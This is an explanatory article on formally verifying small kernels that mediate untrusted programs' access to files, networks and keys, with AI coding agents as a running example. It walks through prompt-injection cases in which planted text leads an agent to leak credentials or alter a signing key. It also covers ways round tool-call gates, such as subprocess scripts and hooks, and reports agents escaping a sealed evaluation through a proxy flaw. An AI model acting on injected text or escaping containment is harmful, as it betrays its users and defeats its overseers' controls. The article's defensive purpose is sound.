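# Formally verifying the small kernels that control untrusted programs' access to files, networks and keys

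## What a mediating kernel is and what a proof about it says

A mediating kernel is a small trusted program that stands between untrusted code and the resources that code could misuse, chiefly files, network connections and secret keys. Every request for one of these resources goes through the kernel, which grants or refuses it. The idea dates from the shared computers of the early 1970s, where the untrusted code belonged to other users. Browsers now use the same arrangement to confine web pages. It also suits AI agents, which are programs that connect a language model to tools and credentials and choose their own actions to pursue a goal. Formally verifying such a kernel means proving, with a computer checking each step, that its code obeys a precise mathematical description of what it may do.

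Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test, fetch a library and publish a signed release. The agent needs to read and edit one project's files, connect to one package server, and obtain signatures made with a secret key that it must never read. The easy way is to run the agent under the developer's own account, but that lets it do anything the developer can.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent in a container whose environment variables hold credentials. Every shell command inherits those variables, so an instruction hidden in the project's documentation can lead the agent to run a command that sends the credentials to an attacker, without any software malfunctioning. Access tokens can be just as broad. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a classic personal access token with repository scope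 gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository that the user can reach. Asking the user to confirm each action may not help much. The same paper cites a vendor whose users approved 93% of the prompts, seemingly more from habit than scrutiny, though many of those requests were no doubt harmless.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes an attack much like the one in the example. An attacker plants a test file that prints an official-looking notice saying that the signing key has changed and that a certain source file needs the new value, which is the attacker's. A list of forbidden files and commands would not block the edit, because editing source files is the agent's job. The only safe assumption for a security argument is that the agent's next command could be anything.

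### Handles, capabilities and ambient authority

The developer's account gives the agent what *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. Similarly, a Unix program that calls open() supplies a file name but no credential, and the system decides whether to grant access based on which user the program runs as.

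A program can misuse its permissions when it acts on names supplied by someone else. The standard example is a compiler with permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission asks the compiler to write its output to a file of that name, and the compiler overwrites the bills. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy. A coding agent that edits a key file because a test printed the file's name is another example.

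A capability is an unforgeable reference to one resource that also carries the right to use it in certain ways. Under this scheme, the agent in the example would start with a capability for the project's directory, another for connections to the package server, and a third for a service that accepts a release and returns a signature. It would have no reference to the developer's other files, so it could not even request them.

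A system needs a mechanism to make capabilities unforgeable, and *PSOS Revisited*, Neumann and Feiertag's retrospective on the design of the Provably Secure Operating System, describes one. The hardware marked each capability with a tag bit that ordinary instructions could not alter, and only two instructions could produce capabilities. One created a new capability, and the other copied an existing one with the same rights or fewer.

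Handles in ordinary systems are close to this. When a Unix program opens a file, the kernel returns a small number, the file descriptor, which the program supplies whenever it reads or writes. The number is only an index into a table that the kernel keeps for that program, so the program can't gain access to anything new by making up a number. Miller and colleagues rate file descriptors as nearly capabilities. They differ in how they spread, because programs pass descriptors to each other through sockets, and a conventional list of permissions controls access to those sockets.

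Some experimental evidence suggests that narrower authority helps agents in practice. Bouras and colleagues added a permission check to an existing coding agent. It fixes the permissions for a task before the agent reads any project file and keeps them in a table that the model cannot change. It does not rely on recognising malicious text. The planted instruction took effect in 3 of 75 runs, against 33 to 47 of 75 under the other arrangements they tried, and the agent still completed 68 of 75 repairs. However, the experiment covered only five small Python tasks, and the paper contains no machine-checked proof.

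### The reference monitor

The classic statement of what a mediating program must be like comes from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, the report of a panel that advised the United States Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and the panel assumed that one of them would be hostile and able to write programs. Its answer was the reference monitor, the notion that a system checks every reference by any program to any program, data or device against a list of what that program may do. The panel set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

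- It must be tamper-proof. If the coding agent can edit the file that holds its own permissions, the permissions mean nothing.
- It must always be invoked. An agent that can start a helper program with unchecked network access has a way round the kernel.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the other two requirements.

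Anderson showed that GCOS III, a commercial system of the day, met none of these requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which was a kind of reference monitor. But programs called on the supervisor, the core of the operating system, for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the supervisor itself was counted as the checking mechanism, that mechanism ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. The system also failed to resist tampering, since several teams had already broken into it.

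The argument about the supervisor applies to any program for which a system suspends its checks. That program becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements. "Trusted computing base" is the modern term for everything that must be correct for the security guarantee to hold. A component is "trusted" in this sense if a fault in it can break the guarantee, whether or not it deserves confidence. For a mediating kernel, the base normally also includes components such as the compiler and the processor.

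Smallness matters even more for proof than for inspection. Klein, a member of the project that verified the seL4 microkernel, notes in the survey *Operating System Verification* that verification effort can grow exponentially with program size, or worse. One reason is that the parts of a kernel depend on each other. Proof writers have to find the invariants, the facts that hold before and after every call to the kernel, and then show that no operation breaks any of them. Each new operation must preserve all the existing invariants, and it may add new ones that every existing operation must preserve. A microkernel, which leaves out device drivers and file systems, typically has around 10,000 lines of C. Specialised kernels can be far smaller. In *Quark*, Jang, Tatlock and Lerner reasoned about a few hundred lines to constrain a web browser of about a million.

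### Specifications, policies and ways of checking them

Nobody can prove that a kernel is "secure" until someone has written down what that means. A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what the kernel may and may not do. Klein gives a simple one for access to resources:

for every user U and every resource R, if (U, R) ∈ access, then (U, R) ∈ policy.

Here "access" is the set of pairs in which the user can actually reach the resource, and "policy" is the set of pairs that somebody has decided to permit. The formula stays the same when the administrator changes the policy. A policy can also be more than a table of pairs. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for coding agents, uses a rule that allows an upload only if the file's contents are public. Under this rule, an agent may upload a status report, but if it then copies a sensitive inventory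 into the report, the monitor refuses the same upload command.

Formulas of this kind are easy to get wrong. In symbols, "for every program there is a file it may read" and "there is a program that may read every file" differ by little more than the order of two quantifiers.

One way to check code against its specification is to test it on chosen inputs, but tests can miss errors on other inputs. Suppose the kernel confines the agent to /project by checking that each path begins with those characters. It could pass ten thousand tests and still grant access to /project/../secrets/key, where the two dots lead back out of the directory. Deliberate attacks on the system have the same limit. Anderson observed that when a team of expert attackers fails to get in, one can conclude only that the system's security is unknown.

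Model checking is more thorough. A model checker explores the possible states of a model of the system and looks for one that violates the property. If it covers every state, the result holds for the whole model. This is difficult because there are so many states. A single kilobyte of memory can be in 2^8192 of them. Model checkers can treat many states at once, but they often work on a simplified model, and the code may behave differently from that model.

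A proof covers all cases by reasoning about them in general. For the path check, it would have to show that every path the kernel accepts, whatever its length or form, leads to a file inside the project. An attempt to prove this for the faulty check would fail and reveal the problem with the two dots.

Engineers use two kinds of tool to prove properties of code. One is an automatic solver, which takes a formula and searches for values that make it true. To prove a property, an engineer encodes the code's behaviour together with the negation of the property, so that any solution is a counterexample. If the solver establishes that no solution exists, the property holds. Solvers need little human guidance, but the simplest accept only statements about true-or-false variables, and for richer formulas the search may never finish.

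A proof assistant, such as Isabelle or Rocq, accepts a far more expressive language that can describe a whole kernel readably. A person must supply the main ideas of the proof, and the assistant checks every step. Its reliability rests on the same principle as the mediating kernel. Klein explains that in Isabelle only a small core can create theorems, and the rest of the system must go through that core to create one. A bug outside the core can prevent a proof but cannot make a false statement pass as a theorem. Other assistants write out the finished proof so that a small independent program can recheck it.

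It therefore does not matter who wrote a proof or how, which is why people can rely on proofs written largely by AI agents, such as the one that two MIT researchers completed in 2026 for the teaching kernel xv6. A reviewer needs the formal statements and the proof, and should focus on the statements.

### Early verified kernels

Work began soon after Anderson's report. Walker, in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems*, a 1980 account from the Department of Defense, lists kernel projects from 1973 onward at the MITRE Corporation, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and elsewhere. Most proved less than they had promised. By Klein's account, the UCLA team finished about 90% of its specifications and 20% of its code proofs, and its system ran up to ten times slower than standard Unix in some cases. Neumann and Feiertag concede that their Provably Secure Operating System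 was never proven secure, since the team carried out only a few illustrative proofs. Ford Aerospace built another system, which the *KSOS Final Report* (1981) presents as a provably secure replacement for Unix. Honeywell's SCOMP reached the market, and *Analysis of a kernel verification* calls it the first commercially available formally verified operating system. However, the evaluation standard it aimed at required formal specification and verification of the design. If the proof must reach the code, the first verified kernel was Kit, according to Klein. It had 620 lines of assembly source, and Bevier (1988), in *Kit*, proved that it keeps a fixed number of tasks isolated from each other. Kit had no file system and could not create new tasks, and no one seriously attempted to verify a larger kernel for more than a decade.

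### The form of the theorem

Kit is small enough to show what a theorem about a kernel looks like. Bevier described two machines mathematically. One is a computer with memory, registers and the kernel's machine code. The other is an abstract kernel, which has little more than a list of tasks, some message buffers and a rule for whose turn it is. A function, here called "up", translates any state of the computer into the state of the abstract kernel that it represents. The theorem states that for every good state s of the computer, and every sequence e of outside events, there is a matching sequence e′ such that

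up(computer(s, e′)) = abstract(up(s), e).

By the first theorem, running the computer and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating first and then running the abstract kernel. A second theorem similarly connects the abstract kernel to a description of a single task, in which the task's private memory clearly cannot change while other tasks are running. The two theorems together prove that this isolation also holds for the machine code.

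The theorem holds for every good state, and a good state puts no restriction on a task's program, which sits in the task's own memory and is part of s. So the theorem covers every program that a task could contain, including hostile ones. It also covers interrupts that arrive at awkward moments, since those are among the outside events. It assumes that a real computer behaves like the mathematical one, which Bevier names as the fundamental assumption of the work.

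Kit's theorem finds a run of the computer to match each run of the abstract kernel. Later proofs generally go the other way and show that every run of the code is one that the specification allows. For security this is the more useful direction, because it leaves no room for extra behaviour. With that adjustment, a theorem about a mediating kernel has this general form:

if the listed assumptions hold, then for every untrusted program P, every sequence of inputs, and every trace t that the kernel and P can produce together, t has the stated property.

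A trace is the ordered list of actions visible from outside, such as opening a file or sending data. For the coding agent, the property could be that every file in the trace belongs to the project and every connection goes to the package server. The signing key needs a different kind of property, because no single trace shows whether a secret has leaked. The proof must compare executions and show that what the agent observes does not depend on the secret, apart from what the signatures must reveal, which is harder to prove. Klein describes how a program could leak a secret one bit at a time by either using up its share of processor time or giving some of it away, while an accomplice measures the timing. A model that does not include time cannot represent this attack.

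The theorem also does not establish whether the permitted actions are wise. An agent allowed to edit source files and request signatures can write a harmful change and have it signed, and every trace in which it does so still has the stated property.

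## Choosing the layer at which access is controlled

A mediating kernel can stop only the requests that pass through it, and its rules can refer only to what those requests contain. Both depend on the layer at which it runs. It could check an agent's tool calls, filter system calls, form part of a language runtime such as WebAssembly, or run beneath all the other software as a microkernel or hypervisor. Requests at higher layers contain more information about what the agent is trying to do, but there are more ways to bypass a check there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the mismatch between the level of the policy and the level of enforcement a semantic gap. For instance, an operating system can restrict which files a browser writes, but only the browser can control which cookies go to which website, because the operating system doesn't distinguish cookies from other data.

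Each possible kernel receives a different part of the same operation. Suppose the coding agent uses curl, a common program for transferring data, to upload report.txt to the package server. The agent's software first issues a tool call containing the command as text. A shell then starts curl, which calls the operating system to open the file, reads its bytes into memory, encrypts them and sends them over a network connection.

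### A gate on tool calls

A gate in the agent's own software receives the whole command before anything runs. It may also have a record of the task and what the agent has read, so it is the easiest place to apply a rule such as "upload only public reports".

A gate that checks tool calls becomes unreliable once the agent can run shell commands. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that once control passes to a subprocess, the application can neither observe nor control it. If the agent puts the upload in a script and then runs "python publish.py", the same bytes go to the same server, but the tool call includes neither the file's name nor the destination. The gate can't treat this as suspicious, because coding agents routinely write and run scripts.

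Tool calls also lack a fixed meaning. The system call that opens a file takes a set list of arguments and has documented effects. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) explains that a tool has a natural-language description, which a model interprets, and that nobody has to declare the tool's side effects. An agent might call a deletion tool with a wildcard because it interpreted "clean up old records" as authorising bulk deletion. A proof about the gate could show that every call it lets through satisfies the rules, but it would not establish anything about what the tools do next.

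Moving the gate into an operating system's kernel makes it harder to bypass. *Governed MCP* (2026) does this for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its gate covers all 20 tools and all 18 functions through which WebAssembly programs reach the system, but not six direct system-call paths. It also relies on a language model to judge whether a call is harmful. Without that judgement, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, falls from 0.789 to 0.357 out of a maximum of 1. Engineers can verify the gate's fixed rules, but they have no exact specification of "harmful" against which to verify the model.

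### Filters on system calls

A program on an ordinary operating system has to make a system call to open a file or a network connection, and so does every program it starts. A filter on system calls therefore covers an upload whether it comes from curl or from an agent's script.

The policy still has to be translated into rules for the filter. *ClawLess* (2026) maps a formal policy, with permissions such as "read" and "write", onto Linux system calls. The mapping has to cover calls that do nearly the same thing, such as open and openat, and calls that need different permissions depending on their arguments. If it misses one of these cases, the agent can bypass the policy. The system call interface is stable, though, so the mapping does not have to change often.

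*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an unverified sandbox of this kind, written in about 7,000 lines of Rust, for commands that agents run on a developer's machine. The sandbox enforces fixed rules through two Linux kernel mechanisms. Landlock limits access to files and network ports, and seccomp blocks system calls outright. Decisions that depend on the details of a request go to a supervisor, a separate process that can allow the call, refuse it or carry it out on the program's behalf.

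When the shell starts curl to upload report.txt, Sandlock can observe the program's name and arguments. Landlock then checks whether report.txt is in a readable directory. When curl tries to connect, the supervisor compares the numeric address with those of the permitted hosts, which it looked up at the start. After that, it handles only encrypted bytes. Several services can share an address, so a permitted address may also lead to an attacker's service. Sandlock can apply rules to individual web requests, but for encrypted traffic the developer must make the confined program trust a certificate that lets Sandlock's proxy decrypt it. The program's name is not much use either, since an attacker can rename curl or write a substitute. Wang and Zheng use the name as a signal for tightening other rules, not for containment.

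Checking system calls from outside the kernel can also create a race condition. A program often passes an argument as a pointer to its own memory. If the supervisor reads a permitted network address there and tells the kernel to continue, the kernel reads the memory again, and another thread may have changed the address in between. Sandlock's supervisor avoids this by copying the address once, checking the copy and using it to make the connection itself. Before inspecting a new program's arguments, it freezes every task that could alter them. A proof about a filter would have to cover these interleavings as well as the filter's rules.

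Under Sandlock's threat model, the confined command may be hostile, but the Linux kernel, the supervisor and the agent software that launches the command are trusted. Kernel vulnerabilities and side channels, such as timing leaks, are out of scope. This threat model is weaker than one that treats the agent as untrusted, because a hijacked agent program might be able to choose the policy. Wang and Zheng ran ten tests of allowed and forbidden actions, and all gave the result the policy required, but ten tests are too few to show much about how Sandlock would fare against a determined attacker. They recommend a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine, for hostile workloads from several customers on one machine.

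Google's gVisor goes further than a filter. It puts a second kernel between the application and Linux. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls itself, which makes them slower and causes some incompatibility with build tools. Neither gVisor nor Linux has a proof of functional correctness. The xv6 proof in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) shows that people can now verify a small Unix-like kernel, but developers' tools are mostly written for much larger kernels.

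### A verified language runtime

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format whose compilers insert checks that keep a program inside its own region of memory. The program cannot make system calls directly, so it calls runtime functions known as hostcalls, and the runtime calls the operating system. The WASI standard defines these hostcalls, and a kernel that mediates them has a much smaller interface to handle than the full set of Linux system calls.

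Ordinary runtimes make mistakes in controlling access. *WaVe* (Johnson, Laufer and colleagues, 2023) describes a bug in Wasmer, a widely used runtime, in the hostcall that deletes a directory. Wasmer checked the path and produced a safe version, but then passed the original path to the operating system. Eight other hostcalls handled the path correctly. The paper's runtime, also called WaVe, is proved not to make such mistakes.

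WaVe's specification describes each system call by its effects. There are seven kinds, including accessing a path, creating a socket and connecting to an address. During verification, an automatic tool, Prusti, keeps a trace of the effects that could occur. For each of WASI's 45 hostcalls, it proves that if the trace was safe before the call, it is still safe afterwards, whatever arguments the program supplies. The trace starts empty and therefore safe, so by induction every sequence of hostcalls is safe, which is the form of theorem that a mediating kernel needs.

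"Safe" has an exact meaning for files. A path must be relative, the runtime must resolve it from the sandbox's root directory, and every prefix p of the path must satisfy

depth(p) ≥ 0,

where an ordinary name adds one to the depth and ".." subtracts one. Take /project as the root. The earlier trick of asking for /project/../secrets/key becomes ../secrets/key, whose final depth is 1 but whose first step has depth −1, so WaVe refuses it. A symbolic link, a file that redirects to another path, could defeat this count, so WaVe expands all links first and proves that none remain in the result. For the network, the program may create only TCP and UDP sockets and connect only to addresses on a list that it cannot change.

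To upload report.txt under WaVe, the developer would need curl compiled to WebAssembly. The runtime would receive the file's path and the server's address, and the proof guarantees that the file is inside the project and the address is on the list. But the policy covers each effect separately and has no rule linking the file to the network connection, so the program may send any file it can read to any server it can reach.

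People have to trust only 1,357 of WaVe's 7,264 lines, including 43 for the safety policy and 567 for the description of the operating system. Johnson and colleagues tested WaVe against the real systems with automatically generated inputs for 24 hours and found no errors in that description. The tests did reveal that WaVe failed to close a file descriptor when shutting down a sandbox. The proof did not catch this bug because it covers isolation, and the bug could exhaust a resource but does not break isolation. WaVe also spent less time on hostcalls than the industrial runtime Wasmtime in all seven applications tested.

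The guarantee has gaps that matter for agents. WaVe assumes that each sandbox has one thread and that no other process changes the files while it resolves a path. A second program working in the same directory could therefore swap in a symbolic link after the check. WaVe also doesn't verify the loader that brings the program into memory, and it relies on the operating system underneath, though a verified one such as seL4 could in principle replace it.

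WaVe also depends on the WebAssembly compiler inserting the memory checks correctly. *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (Johnson, Thien and colleagues) reports an optimisation bug in one compiler that let crafted programs read arbitrary memory. Its tool, VeriWasm, checks the compiled program, so nobody needs to trust the compiler. *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022) instead presents a compiler with machine-checked proofs of safety. Combining WaVe with either would remove most of its dependence on an unverified compiler. WaVe itself seems to have remained a research system. Ecosyste.ms' *WaVe*, an index entry for its code, records the last change in October 2023, and the proposal for WASI sockets has since gained domain-name lookup and a newer kind of network address that WaVe did not verify.

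### Microkernels and hypervisors

In a microkernel system, the file server and the network server are ordinary programs, each with its own memory. To upload the report, curl sends messages first to the file server and then to the network server. The microkernel checks that curl holds a capability for each channel and delivers the messages, but it does not interpret the file name inside them. A proof about the microkernel, such as seL4's, can therefore show that curl communicates only with those two servers. The file server must enforce the rule that curl may open only the project's files, so it becomes a mediating kernel too and needs its own proof. The advantage of this design is that little lies beneath the microkernel apart from hardware and start-up code.

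A hypervisor divides one computer into virtual machines, each running a complete operating system. If the agent has its own virtual machine, the operating system inside handles report.txt, and curl encrypts the file there. The hypervisor handles only memory, disk blocks and network packets, so its rules can't refer to report.txt. The developer has to control access by choosing which files to put in the virtual machine.

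Memory isolation relies on two address translations. The guest operating system translates each program's addresses into what it treats as physical addresses, and a second table translates those into real ones. The software that controls this second table determines which real memory each virtual machine can reach. In the Nitro Isolation Engine, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced in December 2025, that software is a small Rust component that sits beneath the main hypervisor and separates it from customers' virtual machines (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). The rest of the hypervisor must request access from the engine, so a fault in that code should not expose a customer's memory.

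The AWS team used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the Nitro Isolation Engine's code meets its specification. It also proved integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that operations on one virtual machine leave another's private state unchanged. Confidentiality means that an observer learns nothing about a virtual machine's private state except what the specification allows. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs assume the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. AWS has since deployed the engine on all its servers with Graviton5 processors, and it plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs.

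The proofs cover only part of the engine. They were about 260,000 lines long at the announcement, and Becker, Chong, Dockins and colleagues put them at about 330,000 in 2026. By then they covered power management, the main operations for managing virtual machines, and part of the handling of memory faults, but not yet the management of PCI devices, which include network cards. This gap matters for the example of the uploaded report, which leaves the virtual machine through a device.

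Columbia Engineering described SeKVM as the first formally verified system for cloud computing in 2021, before AWS called Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. SeKVM is a version of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and its proof covers machines with several processors. Its structure is much like Nitro's, with a small verified core protecting virtual machines from a large, untrusted hypervisor. Verifying all of KVM and Linux would have been a far bigger task.

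### When the permitted path runs through a large program

All these layers can restrict the agent to a single network address, which makes the program at that address part of the security mechanism. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI, the environment's only network path was a proxy for downloading software packages (The Hacker News, 2026, *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach*). The proxy was a full commercial repository manager, and the agents got out through flaws in it (Green, 2026, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*).

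In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, a security consultant said that the sandbox had worked as designed but the environment around it had not, while an analyst called it a sandbox with a hole. The analyst's description seems more useful, because the proxy was in effect the mediating kernel for the network. All traffic had to go through it, as Anderson's panel required of a reference monitor, but it was much too large for anyone to analyse completely. A verified filter in front of the proxy would have made no difference if it allowed the same traffic.

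OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new controls designed so that compromising one supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet. A much smaller service might be enough for the developer's agent. It could accept a package name and version from a fixed list, fetch the file and check it against a known checksum.

### What decides the choice

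| Layer | What it learns about the upload | What it trusts beneath it | Proofs about the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call gate | The command text, perhaps the task | Agent software and operating system | At most the rules, not the tools' effects |
| System-call filter | Program, file path, network address | Operating system kernel | None for Sandlock |
| WebAssembly runtime | File path, network address | Operating system, and the compiler unless checked | WaVe: memory, files and sockets |
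| Microkernel | Which programs exchange messages | Hardware and start-up code | seL4 |
| Hypervisor | Memory, disk blocks, packets | Hardware and firmware | SeKVM; Nitro in part |

The policy rules out some of these layers. A hypervisor alone cannot enforce a policy that distinguishes between files. If the policy depends on the purpose of an upload, only the tool-call gate has much information about that purpose, and another layer has to control subprocesses. *AgentKernel* (2026) combines a tool-call gate with enforcement in the Linux kernel. It evaluates the tool call, works out which system calls the tool should need, and installs that list in the kernel before the tool starts. The tool and its subprocesses then cannot make system calls outside the list. Proving this guarantee would leave open the harder problem of showing that the list is not too generous, because the guarantee holds even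 if the evaluation was wrong.

The choice of layer also depends on the attacker. A system-call filter is a reasonable choice against a careless agent or a malicious package that uses ordinary commands. It does not protect against an attacker who can exploit the Linux kernel, an attack that Sandlock's threat model excludes. After the events of 2026, assuming that a capable agent cannot find such flaws would be unwise. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, its Linux kernel is treated as untrusted, and exploiting that kernel gives the agent access only to what the virtual machine already contains.

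Convenience, however, favors Sandlock. Agents run many short commands, so start-up delays add up. Wang and Zheng put start-up time at about 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, 100 for the microVM system Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker containers. A developer can avoid most of this delay by keeping one virtual machine running for the whole task, but files and secrets may then accumulate in it. Incompatibility is harder to work around. Python, make and node ran unmodified under Sandlock once they had access to their temporary directories, whereas WaVe can run only programs compiled to WebAssembly.

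Any boundary also has to include the programs that later act on the agent's files. NVIDIA warns that coding tools often run hooks, small commands triggered by events, outside the sandbox. An agent allowed to edit everything in the project could write a hook there that the developer's editor later runs with the developer's full authority. Every write would comply with a rule confining the agent to /project. NVIDIA therefore recommends blocking the agent from making any changes to hook configuration files, even inside the project.

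For the agent in the example, a good arrangement is to confine it in a virtual machine or on a microkernel, with no network connection or files of its own, and give it one channel to a small mediating kernel outside. That kernel would accept a few kinds of request, such as opening a project file, fetching a listed package or signing a release. The virtual machine or microkernel blocks other routes, and the requests carry enough information for the mediating kernel to apply a useful policy. The Quark browser has a similar structure. Someone must adapt the agent's tools to make these requests, and existing programs such as curl will not work until then. The arrangement helps verification because a kernel with a few kinds of request can have a specification short enough for a person to read.

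## Writing the specification, with a browser kernel as the example

Quark, a research browser from 2012, has a kernel of this kind. *Establishing Browser Security Guarantees through Formal Shim Verification*, by Jang, Tatlock and Lerner, follows Quark from its design to the final theorems, which makes it a good example of how to write a specification. Much of the specification is a list of the messages the kernel can receive and the response each should get. Deciding what the list should achieve is harder, and it matters because a proof establishes only the statement as written. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* gives this as a limitation of the xv6 proof, whose result relies on the main theorem being meaningful.

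### Verifying only the shim

WebKit, the engine that Quark uses to display pages and run their scripts, has 969,109 lines of C and C++, which is too many to verify. Jang and colleagues changed about 250 of those lines, put WebKit in sandboxes that can communicate only with the kernel, and verified the kernel instead, which is 859 lines of Coq (now Rocq). They call this formal shim verification, a shim being a thin layer between larger parts.

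Like Kit's theorem, Quark's theorems cover hostile programs, because they hold for every message that a tab could send. Jang and colleagues assume that an attacker can take over every component that handles content from the internet except the kernel, but they trust the sandbox and the operating system, among other things.

According to teaching slides from the University of Washington, the method can be used only if the system can be split into parts and the policy is about resources. The coding agent from the earlier sections meets both conditions if the policy is about files, connections and signatures. A policy such as "the agent must not write insecure code" does not meet the second condition.

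This limit affected Quark's handling of the same-origin policy, a browser rule under which a page may display an image from another site but its scripts may not read the image's data. The tab requests the same file from the kernel in both cases, and the kernel can't observe how the tab then uses it inside WebKit. Jang and colleagues therefore could not easily verify this part of the policy, and WebKit's unverified code still enforces it.

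### Processes and messages

Each tab in Quark is a separate process containing WebKit and a thin Python wrapper. The wrapper turns WebKit's attempts to use the network, the screen or cookies into messages to the kernel. Cookies are small pieces of data that a website stores in the browser, often to show that the user has logged in. Each domain with an open tab has its own cookie process to hold its cookies.

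Two more processes deal with the user. The input process passes on keystrokes and mouse clicks. It reads nothing from the kernel or the other components, so a hostile page has no way to reach it. The output process draws pages on the screen. It handles web content, so an attacker might take it over, but the kernel never reads anything from it.

An attacker who controlled the output process could still draw a false address above a fake bank page. The kernel therefore prints the address as text in its own terminal window, separate from the window that shows the page. This looks odd, but it let Jang and colleagues prove a theorem about the address bar.

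To load a page, the kernel sends the tab a "Go" message with the address. The tab replies with a GetURL request, and the kernel fetches the document and returns it. The tab then renders the page and sends the kernel a picture of it. The kernel forwards the picture to the output process only if the user has selected that tab.

Fetching everything this way is slow, because every byte goes through the kernel and each request needs a new connection. Modern sites keep connections open for minutes at a time. Quark therefore has a second request, GetSoc, for a connection to a given host and port. The kernel opens and connects a socket, then passes its file descriptor to the tab, which then reads from and writes to the socket directly.

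The descriptor is a handle for that one connection, and the tab cannot reconnect it to a different host or port. Quark relies on the operating system and the sandbox to enforce this, because the theorems cover only the kernel. The kernel decides which server the tab talks to, but once it has passed the handle, it cannot control what goes through the connection.

### One socket request

If the kernel granted every GetSoc request, a compromised tab could send the user's data anywhere. Each tab therefore has a fixed domain suffix, such as google.com, which the user enters when opening the tab. The suffix must be exactly one level below a public suffix such as .com or .co.uk. A tab with suffix t may have a socket to host h only if h ≤ t, which means that h is t or a subdomain of t.

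Suppose a tab with the suffix google.com needs a connection to mail.google.com on port 443. The kernel's main loop handles the request as follows:

1. The kernel waits until a channel has data and finds that this tab's channel is ready.
2. It reads the message GetSoc(mail.google.com, 443).
3. It looks up the tab's suffix and checks that mail.google.com ≤ google.com.
4. The check succeeds, so the kernel opens the socket and sends it to the tab. For a host such as attacker.example, it would send an error message instead.
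5. It returns to the start of the loop, with its list of tabs unchanged.

The trace gains two entries. The first records that the kernel read this request from this tab, and the second records that it sent the tab a socket for mail.google.com on port 443. If the kernel had refused the request, the second entry would record the error message instead.

Jang and colleagues considered a stricter rule based on a page's exact origin, which includes the full host name and the port. That rule would have broken Gmail, where a single tab uses frames from both mail.google.com and static.google.com. The rule they chose was still too strict for some other sites, such as Facebook, which loads much of its data from fbcdn.net. They therefore added a hand-written list of extra domains for popular sites, so a tab for facebook.com can open sockets to either domain.

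### Defining a correct trace

The specification has to say which traces are correct, and there are infinitely many of them. Quark's specification does this with an inductive definition, which gives a starting case and a rule for building longer cases from shorter ones:

- The empty trace is correct.
- If tr is correct and step(tr, req, rsp) holds, then rsp ++ req ++ tr is correct.

Here ++ joins two lists, and the newest actions come first. The relation step(tr, req, rsp) means that after the trace tr, the right response to the request req is rsp. Its definition is the list of messages and responses, with one rule for each case. Two of the rules deal with sockets:

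- If h ≤ suffix(t), the right response to GetSoc(h, port) from tab t is to send t a socket for that host and port.
- If not, the right response is to send t an error.

Under another rule, when the user presses the key that opens a new tab, the kernel must create the tab and tell it to draw itself.

To prove that the real loop produces only correct traces, Jang and colleagues added the trace to the kernel's state for the proof only, so the running program doesn't store it. Every basic operation has a precondition and a postcondition that mention the trace. For reading n bytes, the precondition is that the channel is open and the trace so far is tr. The postcondition is that exactly n bytes have arrived and the trace is now tr with this read added. Only the basic operations can change the assertion about the trace, so the kernel's code cannot leave out an action or record one that never happened.

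The proof then shows that "the trace so far is correct" is an invariant of the loop, much as WaVe's proof does for its hostcalls. In the socket example, the trace tr is correct when the pass begins, and reading the message adds the request. In the branch where the kernel sends the socket, the check has succeeded, so h ≤ suffix(t). That is the condition in the rule for granting a socket, so the longer trace is correct too. If a programmer had forgotten the check, the proof would need h ≤ suffix(t) to hold for every host, which is false, so Coq would not accept the proof.

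### The security theorems

A trace is correct if it follows the response rules, but the rules themselves could be insecure. Jang and colleagues therefore proved a second set of theorems, which show that every correct trace has certain security properties. These proofs use only the specification, not the kernel's code, so adding one takes fairly little work. Stating the security properties takes 142 lines.

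The theorem about sockets is the simplest. For every correct trace tr,

if "socket for h sent to t" is in tr, then h ≤ suffix(t).

In the formal version, the relation ≤ is a function that returns true or false, and the response rules use the same policy function. Its definition therefore needs to be read as carefully as the theorem. If it compared only the last characters of the two names, it would accept notgoogle.com for a google.com tab, and the theorem would still be true. The theorem's meaning also depends on the hand-written list for sites like Facebook.

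The theorem on cookie integrity concerns the moment when the kernel tells a cookie process p to store a value v under the name k. In any correct trace, the action just before this one is a request from some tab t to store the same k and v, and

domain(p) ≤ suffix(t).

So the kernel never makes up or alters a cookie, and no tab can set one for another domain. A similar theorem, which Jang and colleagues call cookie confidentiality, covers reading cookies.

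For the address bar, which shows the domain suffix, the theorem is that for every correct trace tr,

bar(tr) = suffix(selected(tr)),

where selected(tr) is the tab that the user has selected. A tab can't make the bar show another domain.

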